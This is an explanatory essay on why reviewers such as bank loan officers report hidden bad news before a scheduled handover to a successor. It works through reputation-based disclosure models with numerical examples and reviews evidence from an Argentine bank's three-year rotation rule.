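# Anticipated discovery by a successor: why people report bad news before a scheduled handover

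## What rotation is and four explanations of why it might work

Rotation is the routine reassignment of a task or a client from one person to another after a set time. Banks rotate the officers who manage loans to companies, the US Foreign Service moves its staff from post to post, and a 2002 US law requires audit firms to change the partner in charge of a listed company's audit. Prescott and Townsend (2005), in *Private Information and Intertemporal Job Assignments*, cite a survey that found rotation, in the looser sense of any planned movement of staff between jobs, in 56% of US establishments with more than 50 employees in 1997. People who move lose what they knew about the old job and spend time learning the new one, so an organisation that rotates its staff presumably gets something in return, possibly more honest reporting from people who have a stake in what they report on.

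Suppose a loan officer recommended that the bank lend to a furniture maker, and has looked after the firm for almost three years. On a recent visit the officer learned that the firm's biggest customer has left and that the owner is paying the bank with money borrowed elsewhere. Every month the officer rates the firm from 1 (safest) to 5, and the rating is still 1. Nobody else at the bank visits the firm. If the officer were keeping the file, it would be easy to leave the rating alone and hope for a new customer. But in three months a colleague takes over, who will visit the workshop and read the accounts, and who has no reason to protect a loan that somebody else recommended.

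The officer is a reviewer, meaning someone who must judge and report on something in which they also have a stake. Audit partners and bank examiners can be in the same position, and so can people who test an AI model for dangerous abilities and report to those who decide on its release. The colleague who takes over the files is the successor. Even if the officer's contract sets no financial penalty for a bad rating, the stake can come entirely from career concerns, the incentives people have because they want others to think them able. A failing borrower suggests that the officer chose badly or managed the loan badly, and managers who reach that view may give the next good client to someone else.

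How much a successor can do depends on the kind of information in the file. Hard information is facts, such as accounts and payment records, that a reviewer can hide but that someone else can verify after finding them. Soft information is judgements and impressions that a third party cannot verify. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied loan officers at a bank in Argentina in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*. They class collateral, cash flow and debt as hard information, and the competence and honesty of a firm's managers and the reliability of its financial statements as soft. The officer in the example has both kinds. The loss of the big customer will show in the sales ledger, but the officer's feeling that the owner has stopped telling the truth will not show anywhere. If the successor gets on well with the owner, nobody at the bank can tell which officer is right.

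### Four explanations

The simplest reason a handover might work is that a newcomer takes a fresh look and notices what the previous reviewer missed. This explanation requires no dishonesty. The officer might have heard about the lost customer and sincerely thought it a passing difficulty, because three years of good payments had convinced the officer that the firm was sound. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. *On Horns and Halos* (Müller, 2010) describes it as an unintentional and unknowing selective use of evidence, and proposes job rotation as a natural remedy. Someone with no history with the furniture maker has no earlier opinion to defend, even privately.

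The officer and the owner may also have become too close. People who deal with each other for years do favours, and favours can become bribes. Even without bribes, a reviewer may come to see things as the client does. The UNC School of Government's *Job Rotation Overview of Research* discusses a milder form of the problem, whether regional staff should change counties from time to time in case they align themselves with the local staff. Rules on audit partners partly reflect the same worry, and around 2008 the rating agencies Moody's and S&P began rotating their analysts under pressure from investors and regulators to reduce conflicts of interest. A fixed term limits how close the two sides can become. It also gives the client less reason to cultivate a reviewer, since the client knows in advance when the reviewer will leave.

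Economists have given more attention to a problem with targets called the ratchet effect. If a bank sets next year's lending target from this year's result, an officer who brings in a lot of business shows that the district is an easy one and will have to do as well again for the same pay, so it makes sense to hold back. Rotation removes the reason to hold back because the higher target falls on whoever takes the district next. According to Prescott and Townsend's summary of a 1987 paper by Ickes and Samuelson, the employer would do better under a long-term contract that did not punish good results, but can commit to one only by moving people around. Hertzberg and colleagues add that rotation solves the problem only if an employee's career prospects do not depend on how well they seem to have done in earlier assignments.

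The officer with the failing furniture maker has no such problem with targets, has taken no favours, and already knows the bad news. The officer keeps the rating at 1 because an admission would harm their reputation. The coming handover changes the consequences of staying silent. If the officer says nothing and the successor reports the failing firm, managers learn that the loan went bad and that the officer either missed or concealed it. If the officer admits it now, managers learn that the loan went bad and that the officer was at least alert enough to see it. Anticipated discovery is the expectation that a successor will find and report what the present reviewer leaves out, and it can change the reviewer's conduct before the successor has opened the file.

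For this to work, the successor must have a reason to look. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) argue in *Costs of Job Rotation* that successors are likely to put effort into half-finished jobs they inherit if management can independently check their work, as it can when the information is hard. When the information is soft, management cannot tell whether the old reviewer or the new one is to blame.

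Organisations also have other reasons to rotate staff, though most have little to do with candour. Employees may like variety, or learn skills in one job that help in another. *Job Rotation as a Learning Mechanism* (Ortega, 2001) treats rotation as a way for a firm to learn how productive its employees are and which of its activities make money, with the largest gains when it knows least about both at the start.

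Prescott and Townsend describe a subtler gain, which comes from the employee's ignorance. One of their examples has two types of project and three ways of working. Hard work yields a high output 60% of the time on either type. The other two methods are lazy. On each type, one of them has a 20% chance of a high output and the other has none, but the better one differs between the two types. An employee who knows the type can pick the lazy method with the 20% chance. An employee whom the firm has just moved doesn't know the type, so either lazy method offers only 10% on average. Hard work then compares better, so a smaller bonus is enough to induce it. This is nearly the reverse of the fresh look, because the firm gains from what the newcomer doesn't know.

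### When each would change what people report

Comparing organisations that rotate with those that do not would do little to distinguish the four explanations, since any of them could improve reports on average. The timing of changes in reports is more informative. It also helps to ask what would happen if the organisation cancelled an expected handover at the last minute.

| Explanation | When conduct should change | If the handover is cancelled on the day |
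|---|---|---|
| Fresh look | After the handover, once the newcomer has studied the file | No improvement, since no newcomer arrives |
| Ending cosy relationships | Throughout the term, compared with an open-ended assignment | The improvement up to that day remains |
| Ratchet effect | In any period whose results will set somebody else's target | The improvement up to that day remains |
| Anticipated discovery | Shortly before the handover | The improvement up to that day remains |

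If reviewers who expected to leave but then stayed became more candid as the handover date approached, a newcomer's fresh look cannot explain the change, because no newcomer arrived. Hertzberg and colleagues rely on this reasoning in their study of the Argentine bank, where internal policy made a handover likely, but not certain, at three years.

The officer knows from the first day that a successor will come, but anticipated discovery should affect reports only near the end of a term. Before then, the officer has a reason to stay silent, because the furniture maker may find another customer and the officer may never have to mention the problem. With three months to go, that is much less likely to happen in time. Reports should also be frank just after a handover, because a new officer bears no responsibility for the state of the loan. If this explanation is right, reports should be frank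 at the start of an assignment, grow too optimistic in the middle, and become frank again as the next handover approaches.

Frankness at the start of an assignment does little to separate the explanations, however, because a successor's first reports should be better both if the newcomer sees more and if the newcomer merely has less to hide. The amount of bad news that comes out before and after the handover is a better guide. If rotation works mainly because newcomers notice more, bad news should cluster after the handover. If it works because people fear what the successor will find, most of it should come out beforehand, and the successor should find fairly little.

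The ratchet effect can also change behavior near the end of a term. An officer with yearly targets and a three-year assignment has reason to hold back in the first two years but not in the last. Because this officer has been hiding how well things could go, an approaching handover should bring more effort and better results. It should bring out bad news when an officer has been hiding problems to protect their reputation.

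The explanation based on cosy relationships is harder to rule out. A limit on their length ought to affect conduct from the beginning, since both sides know the end date. But a reviewer who is about to lose a client also gains less and less from pleasing that client, and so might do fewer favours in the final months even if nobody were going to read the file afterwards. (The reviewer might equally do more, as a last chance.) A burst of bad news just before a handover is therefore consistent with fading loyalty as well as with anticipated discovery. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence beyond dates, in particular whether reviewers suffer more when a successor exposes a problem than when they report it themselves.

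### Where the idea came from

Governments rotated officials long before economists studied the practice. *Between heaven and earth* (Brown and Xie, 2015) describes how the Chinese court under the Han dynasty (206 BCE to 220 CE) barred the administrators it appointed from serving in their home districts and kept their terms to a few years. The court also sent inspectors to check whether they were fraternising with powerful local people. The bar on home service was meant to prevent collusion with local interests and to make it easier for officials to carry out harsh policies, which they might have been reluctant to impose on people close to them.

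The German sociologist Max Weber described the later form of this system in *The Religion of China* (English translation, 1951). Officials served for three years and then had to move to another province, or at least to another office, while so-called censors spied on them. Weber thought these measures stopped officials from becoming independent powers like feudal lords and helped hold the empire together outwardly. But they also kept officials from becoming established where they served. A newly arrived mandarin often could not understand the local dialect and did not know the provincial law, which rested on precedent. He therefore depended on an unofficial adviser, an educated local man whom he called his teacher, and on assistants he paid himself. Real power passed to these unofficial subordinates, who stayed when he moved on.

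Hertzberg and colleagues credit Weber with the point that rotation makes a bureaucracy easier to monitor, citing a book other than *The Religion of China*. In *The Religion of China*, rotation is meant to keep officials from putting down roots, which fits the explanation about cosy relationships. Censors do the monitoring, and the next holder of the office plays no part in it. Brown and Xie, who reject much of Weber's account, add that Han officials rose by having a reputation for virtue and needed the local population to vouch for it. Career concerns therefore gave even an official on a short term a reason to side with the locals rather than the centre.

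*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) was a step towards the modern argument. Moral hazard is the economist's term for the problem that arises when people can act in their own interest because nobody observes what they do. The article argues, among other things, that comparing workers with one another is useful to an employer only for the information it yields. Rotation is one source of such information, because it provides "independent readings of the circumstances in which tasks are being carried out". If two successive managers of the same branch both do badly, the branch is probably a poor one, but if only the first does badly, the employer has reason to suspect that manager. The argument covers what the employer can infer afterwards, but not how the first manager behaves when expecting the comparison.

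*Using Job Rotation to Extract Employee Information* (Arya and Mittendorf, 2004) examines what employees report before they change tasks. Employees learn privately how productive a task is and would normally keep that to themselves, since the firm could use it against them. Employees who know they are about to switch tasks report freely, because the firm will use the report mainly to evaluate whoever comes next. The newcomer, who knows less about the task, is also easier to motivate. However, the firm has to pay people extra to take on unfamiliar work. Prescott and Townsend reach a similar result, in which an agent reports truthfully as long as the agent's pay does not depend on the report.

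That condition fails for the loan officer. The officer still has career concerns after moving to new files, so an admission about the furniture maker will count against the officer anywhere in the bank. In Arya and Mittendorf's account, employees speak up because the move has made it safe, whereas the loan officer speaks up, if at all, because the move has made silence more dangerous. Hertzberg and colleagues combined career concerns with the prospect of a successor and worked out when that danger is great enough to make the officer speak up.

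## Why a reviewer hides bad news and how a successor changes the choice

Hertzberg and colleagues reduce the problem to one borrower, two loan officers and three periods. The bank commits in advance either to keep the same officer throughout or to bring in the other officer for the last period. The middle period therefore represents the months just before a possible handover, and the last period the months just after it.

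Each officer is either able or less able, with equal probability, and neither the officer nor the bank knows which. Officers care only about how able the bank thinks they are. Their pay does not depend on what they report, partly because rewarding them for marking loans down would distort their advice on whether to lend.

An able officer sets better lending terms, so the borrower's prospects are good with probability p > 1/2, compared with 1 − p for a less able officer. If the prospects are bad, an able officer notices with probability q > 1/2, and a less able one with probability 1 − q. An officer who doesn't notice sees nothing unusual, just as if the borrower were healthy.

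An officer who finds trouble with a borrower can prove it to the bank or say nothing. Nobody can prove trouble that doesn't exist, so officers cannot invent bad news, but they can always pretend to have none. When an officer reports nothing, the borrower may be healthy, or the officer may have missed the trouble or be hiding it.

The borrower's prospects can also change, for better or worse, between the first period and the middle one, with a probability below one half. After that they stay the same.

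### Why the officer hides, and why the officer waits

When an officer admits that a loan is failing, the failure suggests to the bank that the officer is less able, but noticing it suggests that the officer is able. Which is the stronger evidence depends on whether p is larger than q.

Suppose p = 0.8, so able officers have failing loans 20% of the time and less able officers 80% of the time, and q = 0.75, so able officers notice trouble 75% of the time and less able officers 25% of the time. The odds that the officer is able start at 1 to 1. The failing loan cuts them to 1 to 4, and noticing the trouble raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of 0.43. The officer therefore looks worse after reporting than at the start. If q were above 0.8, the odds would end up better than even and the officer would be happy to report. Hertzberg and colleagues concentrate on the case where p exceeds q, which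 fits what happened to officers' careers in Argentina when they marked down clients they had managed for years.

In the first period the officer always hides bad news when p exceeds q, because the borrower's prospects may still recover.

Delay also makes an admission less damaging, because the loan may have gone bad through bad luck. If there is a 10% chance that prospects change, an able officer's loan is good in the middle period with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a less able officer's with probability 0.26. After an admission in the middle period, the bank puts the probability that the officer is able at (0.26 × 0.75) / (0.26 × 0.75 + 0.74 × 0.25) = 0.51, compared with 0.43 after the same admission a period earlier.

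An officer may therefore become more candid over time even without a successor. In the model, an officer who stays in charge throughout admits the problem in the middle period if q is above the diluted figure of 0.74, and hides it for good if q is below. The possibility of candour without a successor disappears as the chance of a change in prospects approaches zero.

The successor isn't responsible for the loan, so they can only gain by reporting that it is failing. Finding the failure raises the bank's estimate of the probability that the successor is able from 0.50 to q, which is 0.75 here. A successor who stays silent also risks being blamed later, once the loan has become their responsibility. A successor who could invent bad news would therefore do so, and the bank would soon stop believing successors, so the model needs reports that can be verified.

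Hertzberg and colleagues assume that the successor is equally likely to be able, with a q chance of noticing the trouble, or less able, with a 1 − q chance. The average chance of noticing is therefore one half for any value of q. This figure follows from the model's assumptions and is not estimated from the bank's records.

### A worked example

The effect of a successor is easiest to see in a simpler version of the model. In this version, prospects never change, and the officer's reputation counts only once, at the end, when it is the probability the bank assigns to the officer being able. Any candour is then due to the successor and not to the passage of time.

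In a hypothetical group of 4,000 officers, 2,000 are able and 2,000 are less able, again with p = 0.8 and q = 0.75. Among the able officers, 400 have a failing borrower, of whom 300 notice and 100 do not. Among the less able officers, 1,600 have a failing borrower, of whom 400 notice and 1,200 do not.

An officer who reports a failing borrower reveals that they had one and noticed. Of the 700 officers in that position, 300 are able, so the bank puts the probability that this officer is able at 300/700 = 0.43.

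Suppose there is no successor and the bank expects officers to hide bad news. All 4,000 stay silent, so the bank learns nothing from silence and still puts the chance that an officer is able at 2,000/4,000 = 0.50. Reporting a problem would lower that to 0.43, so the officer hides it. The officer would also hide it if the bank expected honesty. The silent officers would then be the 1,700 able and 1,600 less able ones who had nothing to report, and the bank would put the chance that an officer who secretly joined them is able at 1,700/3,300 = 0.52.

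Now add a successor who catches half of the hidden problems, and suppose the bank expects officers to report whatever they know. An officer who hides a problem faces two possible outcomes:

- **Exposure.** The successor reports the failing borrower. The bank expected honesty, so it concludes that the officer never noticed. Officers who missed a failing borrower number 100 able and 1,200 less able, so the bank's belief falls to 100/1,300 = 0.08.
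- **Escape.** The successor reports nothing. This is also what happens to the 1,600 able and 400 less able officers with healthy borrowers, and to half of those who honestly missed a problem, 50 able and 600 less able. The bank's belief rises to 1,650/2,650 = 0.62.

Each outcome has a probability of one half, so silence is worth 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.35 on average. Reporting is worth 0.43, so the officer reports.

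An officer who hides bad news and gets caught fares badly because the bank takes the concealment for incompetence. The model includes no fine or penalty for dishonesty. The officer did notice the trouble but gave up the credit for noticing it by staying silent.

If the successor catches only one hidden problem in four, exposure still leaves the officer with a reputation of 0.08, but more of the officers who missed something now escape, 75 able and 900 less able. Escape therefore leaves a lower reputation than before, 1,675/2,975 = 0.56, but it is more likely. Silence is worth 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.44, just above the 0.43 from reporting, so the officer hides the problem again.

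A high chance of detection isn't enough to make officers report bad news if noticing trouble is only weak evidence of ability. Suppose q falls to 0.55 and the successor again catches half. Then 220 able and 720 less able officers notice that their borrowers are failing, so the probability that an officer who admits it is able is 220/940 = 0.23. The probability is 180/1,060 = 0.17 for an officer who stays silent and is exposed, which is hardly any worse, and 1,690/2,530 = 0.67 for one who escapes. Silence is therefore worth 0.42 on average, far more than an admission.

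| Case (p = 0.8 throughout) | Owning up | Exposure | Escape | Silence, on average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.75, no successor | 0.43 | – | – | 0.50 | Silence |
| q = 0.75, successor catches one half | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.35 | Owning up |
| q = 0.75, successor catches one quarter | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Silence |
| q = 0.55, successor catches one half | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.42 | Silence |

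### The general rule

The comparison in each row comes down to a simple condition. Measure both costs against the best outcome for an officer with a secret, which is to stay silent and escape. Owning up costs the difference between escape and admission. Exposure costs the difference between escape and exposure. The officer should report when

detection chance > (cost of owning up) / (cost of exposure).

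The detection chance is the probability that the successor both finds the problem and reports it. The officer reports the problem first if the loss from owning up, divided by the loss from being exposed, is below that chance. With q = 0.75 and a detection chance of 0.50, the officer loses 0.623 − 0.429 = 0.194 by owning up and 0.623 − 0.077 = 0.546 if exposed. The ratio is 0.36, so the officer reports. If the detection chance is 0.25, the ratio is 0.28, and the officer narrowly prefers to hide the problem. With q = 0.55 the ratio is 0.87, so the officer hides the problem even when the detection chance is 0.50.

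The ratio changes a little with the detection chance, because a bank thinks better of officers who have come through a thorough successor's review. With this effect included, the officer is indifferent between reporting and hiding bad news at a detection chance of about 0.29 when q is 0.75 and about 0.89 when q is 0.55. Almost no realistic successor would have a detection chance as high as 0.89.

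When the information is soft, the detection chance may be close to zero however talented the successor is.

The calculations with a successor assumed that the bank took silence for ignorance. If the bank instead assumes that officers hide whatever they find, an exposed officer looks like any other officer with a failing loan. The bank's belief is then 400/2,000 = 0.20 instead of 0.08, so exposure hurts less. With a successor who catches half, escape is worth 0.60 and silence is worth 0.40 on average, so the officer still reports, which is worth 0.43. But reporting is now better than silence only if the detection chance exceeds about 0.38.

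When q is between 0.29 and 0.38, reporting and hiding are both stable. Officers report bad news if the bank expects them to, and hide it if the bank expects them to hide it. Hertzberg and colleagues find the same for a middle range of q in their full model. Two banks with the same rotation policy could therefore get quite different reports.

Under this rule, a bank may also not need to carry out every handover it threatens. In the example with q = 0.75 and a successor who catches half, silence is worth 0.35 if the handover goes ahead and 0.52 if it doesn't. Owning up is better when the handover is more than about 52% likely. Hertzberg and colleagues conclude that rotating people at random could give officers a reason to be honest while lowering the cost of moving them.

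### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the knowledge that a bank loses at a handover, and the fact that an officer who expects to leave has less reason to gather it. Hertzberg and colleagues acknowledge both omissions. They also acknowledge that the model, taken literally, recommends handing the borrower over as often as possible, because handovers cost nothing in it. A real bank would not do that. The Argentine bank tolerated some misleading ratings between handovers, which suggests that more frequent handovers would have cost it a good deal. In favor of handovers, Bhowal and colleagues point out that a detailed audit would probably cost more than letting a successor do the checking.

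A bank could also avoid the conflict by having one person lend and another report. Hertzberg and colleagues ask why banks don't do this, and tentatively suggest that borrowers may not cooperate with an officer whose only task is to find bad news.

The model also assumes that the successor will report. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents*, examines what keeps monitors accurate when each one investigates the one before. A monitor must lose more from a wrongful accusation than they gain from claiming to have found something. Among the loan officers, this condition holds because reports must be verifiable.

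Strulovici's other condition is harder to meet. The monitor's reward for finding evidence must be larger than the guilty person's punishment. Otherwise, the guilty person can pay the monitor to keep quiet and both will be better off. In the worked example, with q = 0.75 and a successor who catches half, exposure lowers the outgoing officer's reputation by 0.55. Reporting raises the successor's reputation by only about 0.31, from roughly 0.44 for finding nothing to 0.75, so both could gain from a deal to keep quiet. The figure for finding nothing is below one half because an able successor would more often have found something.

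An officer can't transfer reputation to a colleague the way they could transfer money, but colleagues can do each other favours. The officers at the Argentine bank all worked in the same building, and someone who inherits files this year may expect to pass some on next year. If successors are lenient for that reason, the detection chance could be low even when they read every file carefully.

A file may also be less useful to a successor than it is in the model. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models how managers in the British health service respond when staff report wrongdoing. Managers who stay only briefly record their decisions but not their reasons. Each "unsubstantiated" verdict makes the next manager a little less inclined to believe the staff, although it may have meant only that nobody looked hard. This happens only with turnover, because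 managers who stay remember their reasons. A successor at a bank who inherits several good ratings could make a similar mistake and see no reason to visit the furniture maker's workshop.

Short stays also weaken the fear of exposure in Ercole's model. A manager who turns a report away faces a penalty if the truth comes out, but weighs that penalty by the chance of exposure and by how much they care about the future. If each year counts half as much as the year before, a penalty three years away counts for one eighth of its full size. If the chance of exposure is also only one in four, it counts for about 3%, so raising the penalty does very little. The loan officers in Argentina were in a different position, because the handover was at most a few months away and nearly all of them stayed at the bank, where a successor's findings could still affect them. An organisation whose staff leave altogether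 when they hand over their files cannot count on the same effect.

Other theorists have found that a second source of information can make people less forthcoming. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study people who hold evidence and cannot lie about it but can pretend to have none. Adding a second informed person makes the first more willing to speak if hiding evidence is costly, and less willing if speaking is costly. If neither is costly, the second person does not change the first one's behaviour.

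A second source affects whether people disclose what they know because they expect it to move opinion towards the truth as they know it. When speaking itself has drawbacks, some people stay silent even though the truth would make them look better, and they can rely on the second source to correct the impression. When hiding itself has drawbacks, the people who still hide are those who look better if they stay silent, so a correction is bad news for them. Penalties for hiding can be large. Kartik and colleagues mention that the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report deaths and injuries over 11 years.

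Reporting bad news can hurt a loan officer's reputation, and it also means a difficult meeting with the owner and a long memo to the credit committee. An officer who would otherwise have reported might leave these tasks to the colleague who arrives in three months. *With a Grain of Salt* has a similar result for company managers.

The managers in *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) must decide whether to speak before outside news about their firm arrives, and that news may be false. Some managers with moderately bad information keep quiet and let the outside source reveal it, though they would have disclosed it if no news were coming. More of them keep quiet when the outside source is more reliable, whereas a better successor makes the loan officer more likely to report.

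The difference is probably in how ignorance is judged. Investors cannot be sure that the manager knew anything, and in Kartik and colleagues' model a person who knows nothing has done nothing wrong. But a loan officer who doesn't know that a client is failing looks like a poor loan officer. Anticipated discovery should therefore encourage reporting most where a competent reviewer would have noticed the problem. If the problem was hard for anyone to spot, q is close to one half, exposure is hardly worse than an admission, and waiting for the successor makes sense. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for officers whom a successor exposes, which would help in those cases because it would punish hiding itself.

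Hakenes and Katolnik (2017), in *On the incentive effects of job rotation*, examine how often to rotate employees. They are more sceptical about rotation because they focus on effort instead of candour. A new employee works hard to make a good impression, but this incentive fades as the firm learns how good the employee is. Moving to a different job can create new uncertainty and so renew the incentive. But it also weakens the incentive by shortening the time over which the employee can benefit from a good reputation in any one job. Because of these opposing effects, there is a single best interval between moves, and moving people more often than that makes them work less. An earlier version, Katolnik and Hakenes (2014), *On the Incentive Effect of Job Rotation*, derives the conditions under which rotation is worthwhile.

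Hakenes and Katolnik's theory has no hidden bad news and no successor who might find it, so it does not contradict the loan officer model. But the two effects depend on opposite conditions. Anticipated discovery works only if the officer's reputation survives the move, since an officer who could start afresh would lose little when a successor found the failing furniture maker. In Hakenes and Katolnik's theory, rotation helps because it makes the firm unsure again how good the employee is. A bank that rotates officers to very different work may therefore get more effort from them in the new job but less honest reports about the old one.

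## Loan officers in Argentina: reports before the handover and careers after it

The loan officers whom Hertzberg and colleagues studied kept doing the same kind of work after a handover, with other borrowers in the same division of the bank. Managers who thought less of an officer because of an old file could give that officer fewer or smaller new ones. An officer's reputation therefore still mattered after the handover, as anticipated discovery requires.

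All the figures below come from an April 2008 draft of the study. Hertzberg and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010, and figures often change between a draft and the printed article. The published abstract makes the same main claims but gives no figures.

### The bank and its three-year rule

The officers worked in a large multinational bank's division for small and medium-sized businesses. Hertzberg and colleagues collected the division's records by hand from December 1997 to December 2004, covering 1,248 firms and 100 loan officers. The firms all had net sales below $50 million and had begun borrowing from the bank in 1997, when it expanded. The median officer looked after ten of them at a time.

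The officer recommended how much to lend to each firm and rated it monthly from 1 to 5. Officers could choose freely only among 1, 2 and 3, because the bank required a 4 or a 5 for firms already in default or foreclosure. An officer could therefore disguise a firm's trouble only until it stopped paying. On average, the ratings predicted default. About 10% of firms rated 1 defaulted within a year, compared with 37% of those rated 2 and 49% of those rated 3.

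Officers earned a fixed salary and a discretionary year-end bonus. Under the bank's policies, an officer could expect a larger bonus if their firms brought in more revenue. Nothing in an officer's contract rewarded accurate ratings.

Under internal policies that apply in every country and division, the bank recommends that an officer work with the same client for no more than three years. In the first two and a half years, the chance that an officer-firm pairing would end in any given month was below 5%. It rose above 15% in the three months before the third anniversary, and fell by half in the six months after that. Of the pairings that reached month 34, 58% ended within the next three months.

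The bank made many handovers for reasons other than the rule. When a firm fell more than 30 days behind with its interest, the bank often gave it to a specialist in restructuring and foreclosure. Comparing reports before and after every handover would therefore mix the effect of the handover with the effect of the firm's financial trouble. The three-year date avoids this problem because it depends only on the day the officer took over the file. Officers also took on firms at different times, so the same officer might be three months from handing over the furniture maker and two years from handing over a bakery.

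### Other banks' ratings as a yardstick

A firm's rating may get worse in the third year because the firm is doing worse. To tell a change in the borrower from a change in the officer's behavior, Hertzberg and colleagues used the Argentine central bank's public credit register, in which every lender recorded each month how much it had lent to each firm and how it rated that firm. The median firm in the study borrowed from seven banks.

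If the furniture maker loses its biggest customer, its other lenders should also find out and lower their ratings. If only one bank's rating gets worse as that bank's deadline approaches, the cause is probably the officer rather than a change in the firm. Officers at the other banks may have their own reasons to hide bad news, but they have no reason to time this to the first bank's deadline.

Hertzberg and colleagues used this yardstick to measure two things. The first was how well an officer's rating predicted that the firm would default in the next 12 months, beyond what the other banks' average rating predicted. If firms rated 2 default no more often than firms rated 1, the bank learns nothing from the officer's choice between the two. The second was optimism, meaning how favourable the officer's rating was compared with the other banks' ratings of the same firm. The calculations allowed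 for differences between officers and for events that affected a whole industry in a particular month.

The officers' ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the other banks' ratings, but the officers also knew things that the other banks did not. When Hertzberg and colleagues predicted default without the officers' ratings, a standard measure of predictive power fell from 0.165 to 0.120.

The comparison with other banks stops in December 2001 because the central bank closed the register to the public from January 2002 to March 2003. Hertzberg and colleagues used the lending bank's own later records to see which firms defaulted and what happened to the officers.

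### Two years of drift and a recovery in the third

The table gives the draft's estimates for each quarter of a pairing. In the middle column, a value of 0 means a firm rated 2 was about 5 percentage points more likely to default within a year than a firm rated 1. A value of 1 means it was about 28 points more likely. The last column is in standard deviations, and a lower number means a more favourable rating.

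| Months since the pairing began | How well the rating predicts default | Average rating, allowing for other banks' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 0.57 | −0.02 |
| 13–15 | 0.57 | −0.08 |
| 16–18 | 0.66 | −0.12 |
| 19–21 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| 22–24 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| 25–27 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| 28–30 | 0.89 | −0.06 |
| 31–33 | 0.79 | −0.02 |
| 34–36 (handover likely) | 0.98 | −0.08 |
| 37–39 | 1.04 | −0.06 |
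| 40–42 | 0.31 | −0.05 |

At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, a rating of 2 signalled a risk of default about 20 points higher than a rating of 1. By the end of the second year the difference had disappeared, so the officer's choice between a 1 and a 2 gave the bank no information it could not have got from the other lenders. During the third year the gap widened by 28 points, with a 2 again signalling a much riskier firm.

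Most of the recovery came between months 25 and 30, when the chance of a handover in any given month was still below 5%. Officers were therefore already responding, before the last weeks, to a date they could see coming. The furniture maker's officer, who still has a rating of 1 on file with three months to go, would have been late compared with officers at this bank.

Average ratings changed less. Officers became more optimistic by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation between the end of the first year and months 19 to 21, but this increase had completely reversed by months 31 to 33. The reversal is equivalent to downgrading about one firm in eight by one grade on the 1-to-5 scale. Since the ratings became so much more predictive, officers must largely have downgraded the right firms.

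The theory fits less well in months 34 to 36, when a handover was most likely. The average rating became more favourable again, which undid about half of the correction. Hertzberg and colleagues treat this as the point where the downgrading stopped. The change is small compared with the margin of error, and the ratings still predicted default well, so it may just be noise.

The estimates begin in month 10, so they do not cover an officer's first months with a firm. Evidence on whether new officers are frank therefore has to come from what happened after handovers. Around handovers required by the rule, the incoming officer's ratings predicted default as well as the outgoing officer's. By months 40 to 42, when some of these firms had a new officer and others still had the old one, the ratings had again lost much of their predictive power.

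### Whether the approaching deadline caused the change

About four in ten pairings of officer and firm continued past the deadline. In those pairings, the officers' ratings lost and regained predictive power in the same way, and their average ratings followed the same path, so a new officer's fresh look at the firm cannot have caused the change.

The ratings also became better predictors of default at firms that kept their officer, where a handover could do no damage. This answers the objection that the handovers themselves caused the defaults that the ratings predicted. A new officer might make mistakes, or might lend too cautiously and push a firm into trouble, and an outgoing officer who foresaw this could lower the rating in good faith.

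Hertzberg and colleagues checked whether the bank had chosen certain officers or firms to move. Neither the firm's rating six months before the deadline nor the officer's record of downgrades predicted a move.

These comparisons are rough. The recovery in the third year was about 1.3 in the table's units. The standard error of the difference between officers who moved and officers who stayed was usually about 0.5, so a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed. The evidence supports a similar response in both groups but does not establish an identical one.

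The bank also used a computer program to rate each firm from its accounts, repayment record and the value of its collateral, and the officer had no say in the result. Hertzberg and colleagues repeated the main calculation with this rating in place of the officer's and found no pattern in its predictive power as the deadline approached. If firms simply became harder to judge in the second year of a relationship and easier in the third, the program's ratings should also have become less predictive and then more predictive.

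They also draw a conclusion from the program's steady performance. Officers had to collect figures for it every month, which kept them in regular contact with the firm, so they probably knew about as much in the second year as in the third and kept some of it back. This is plausible but not certain. An officer could have sent in the furniture maker's accounts every month but stopped visiting the workshop, then gone back for a proper look once a successor was due. That officer would have been idle for a year but would have concealed nothing. A deadline would improve the reports either way, but the remedy for idleness might be different, such as a rule about visits.

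The program's steady performance also helps narrow down what the officers were hiding. The program already used the accounts and the payment record, so the bad news that came out in the third year must have been something else, such as a customer's decision to leave. That decision may not appear in the accounts for months, but an officer who knows about it can point to a cancelled contract.

The model behind the study requires the officers' bad news to be provable. The rating that changed was the one that left room for judgement, but Hertzberg and colleagues infer that a downgrade still needed solid grounds, because new officers rarely downgraded anyone even though they had strong reason to invent bad news about a predecessor's clients. Rotation can do harm where nobody can check what an officer knows, as Bhowal and colleagues found with crop loans in India.

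Another concern is that pairings that last almost three years are unusual. They may last because no bad news came out early, in which case late bad news would be no surprise. To test this, Hertzberg and colleagues took every pairing that had lasted at least 21 months and set a false deadline at the end of the second year. Officers did not become franker at the false deadline. The predictive power of their ratings was close to its lowest then and recovered in the third year, as in the main results.

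Hertzberg and colleagues also checked whether anything else changed near the true deadline. Other banks' ratings of the same firms did not change significantly from one quarter to the next, and neither did the amount those banks lent or the rate at which the firms defaulted. An officer may be too busy to rate firms carefully when several of their files change hands at once, but the pattern remained when the researchers allowed for each officer's circumstances in each month. The pattern also does not seem to come from officers getting to know their clients, since that should make ratings improve steadily.

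Even after these checks, the study's timing leaves one doubt. The firms began borrowing in 1997, so the first three-year deadlines arrived only in about the last year of the comparison with other banks. In the draft's analysis of who was moved, only 284 pairings had lasted 33 months by then. Argentina was in a deep recession, its government defaulted on its debt at the end of 2001, and the draft counts defaults up to December 2002. The calculations account for shocks to a whole industry, and the other banks' ratings account for trouble that several lenders could see. But neither would account for a bank's longest-standing client relationships responding differently to a crisis. The false deadline gives some reassurance, but a similar study from calmer years would give more.

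### What the bank did with the ratings

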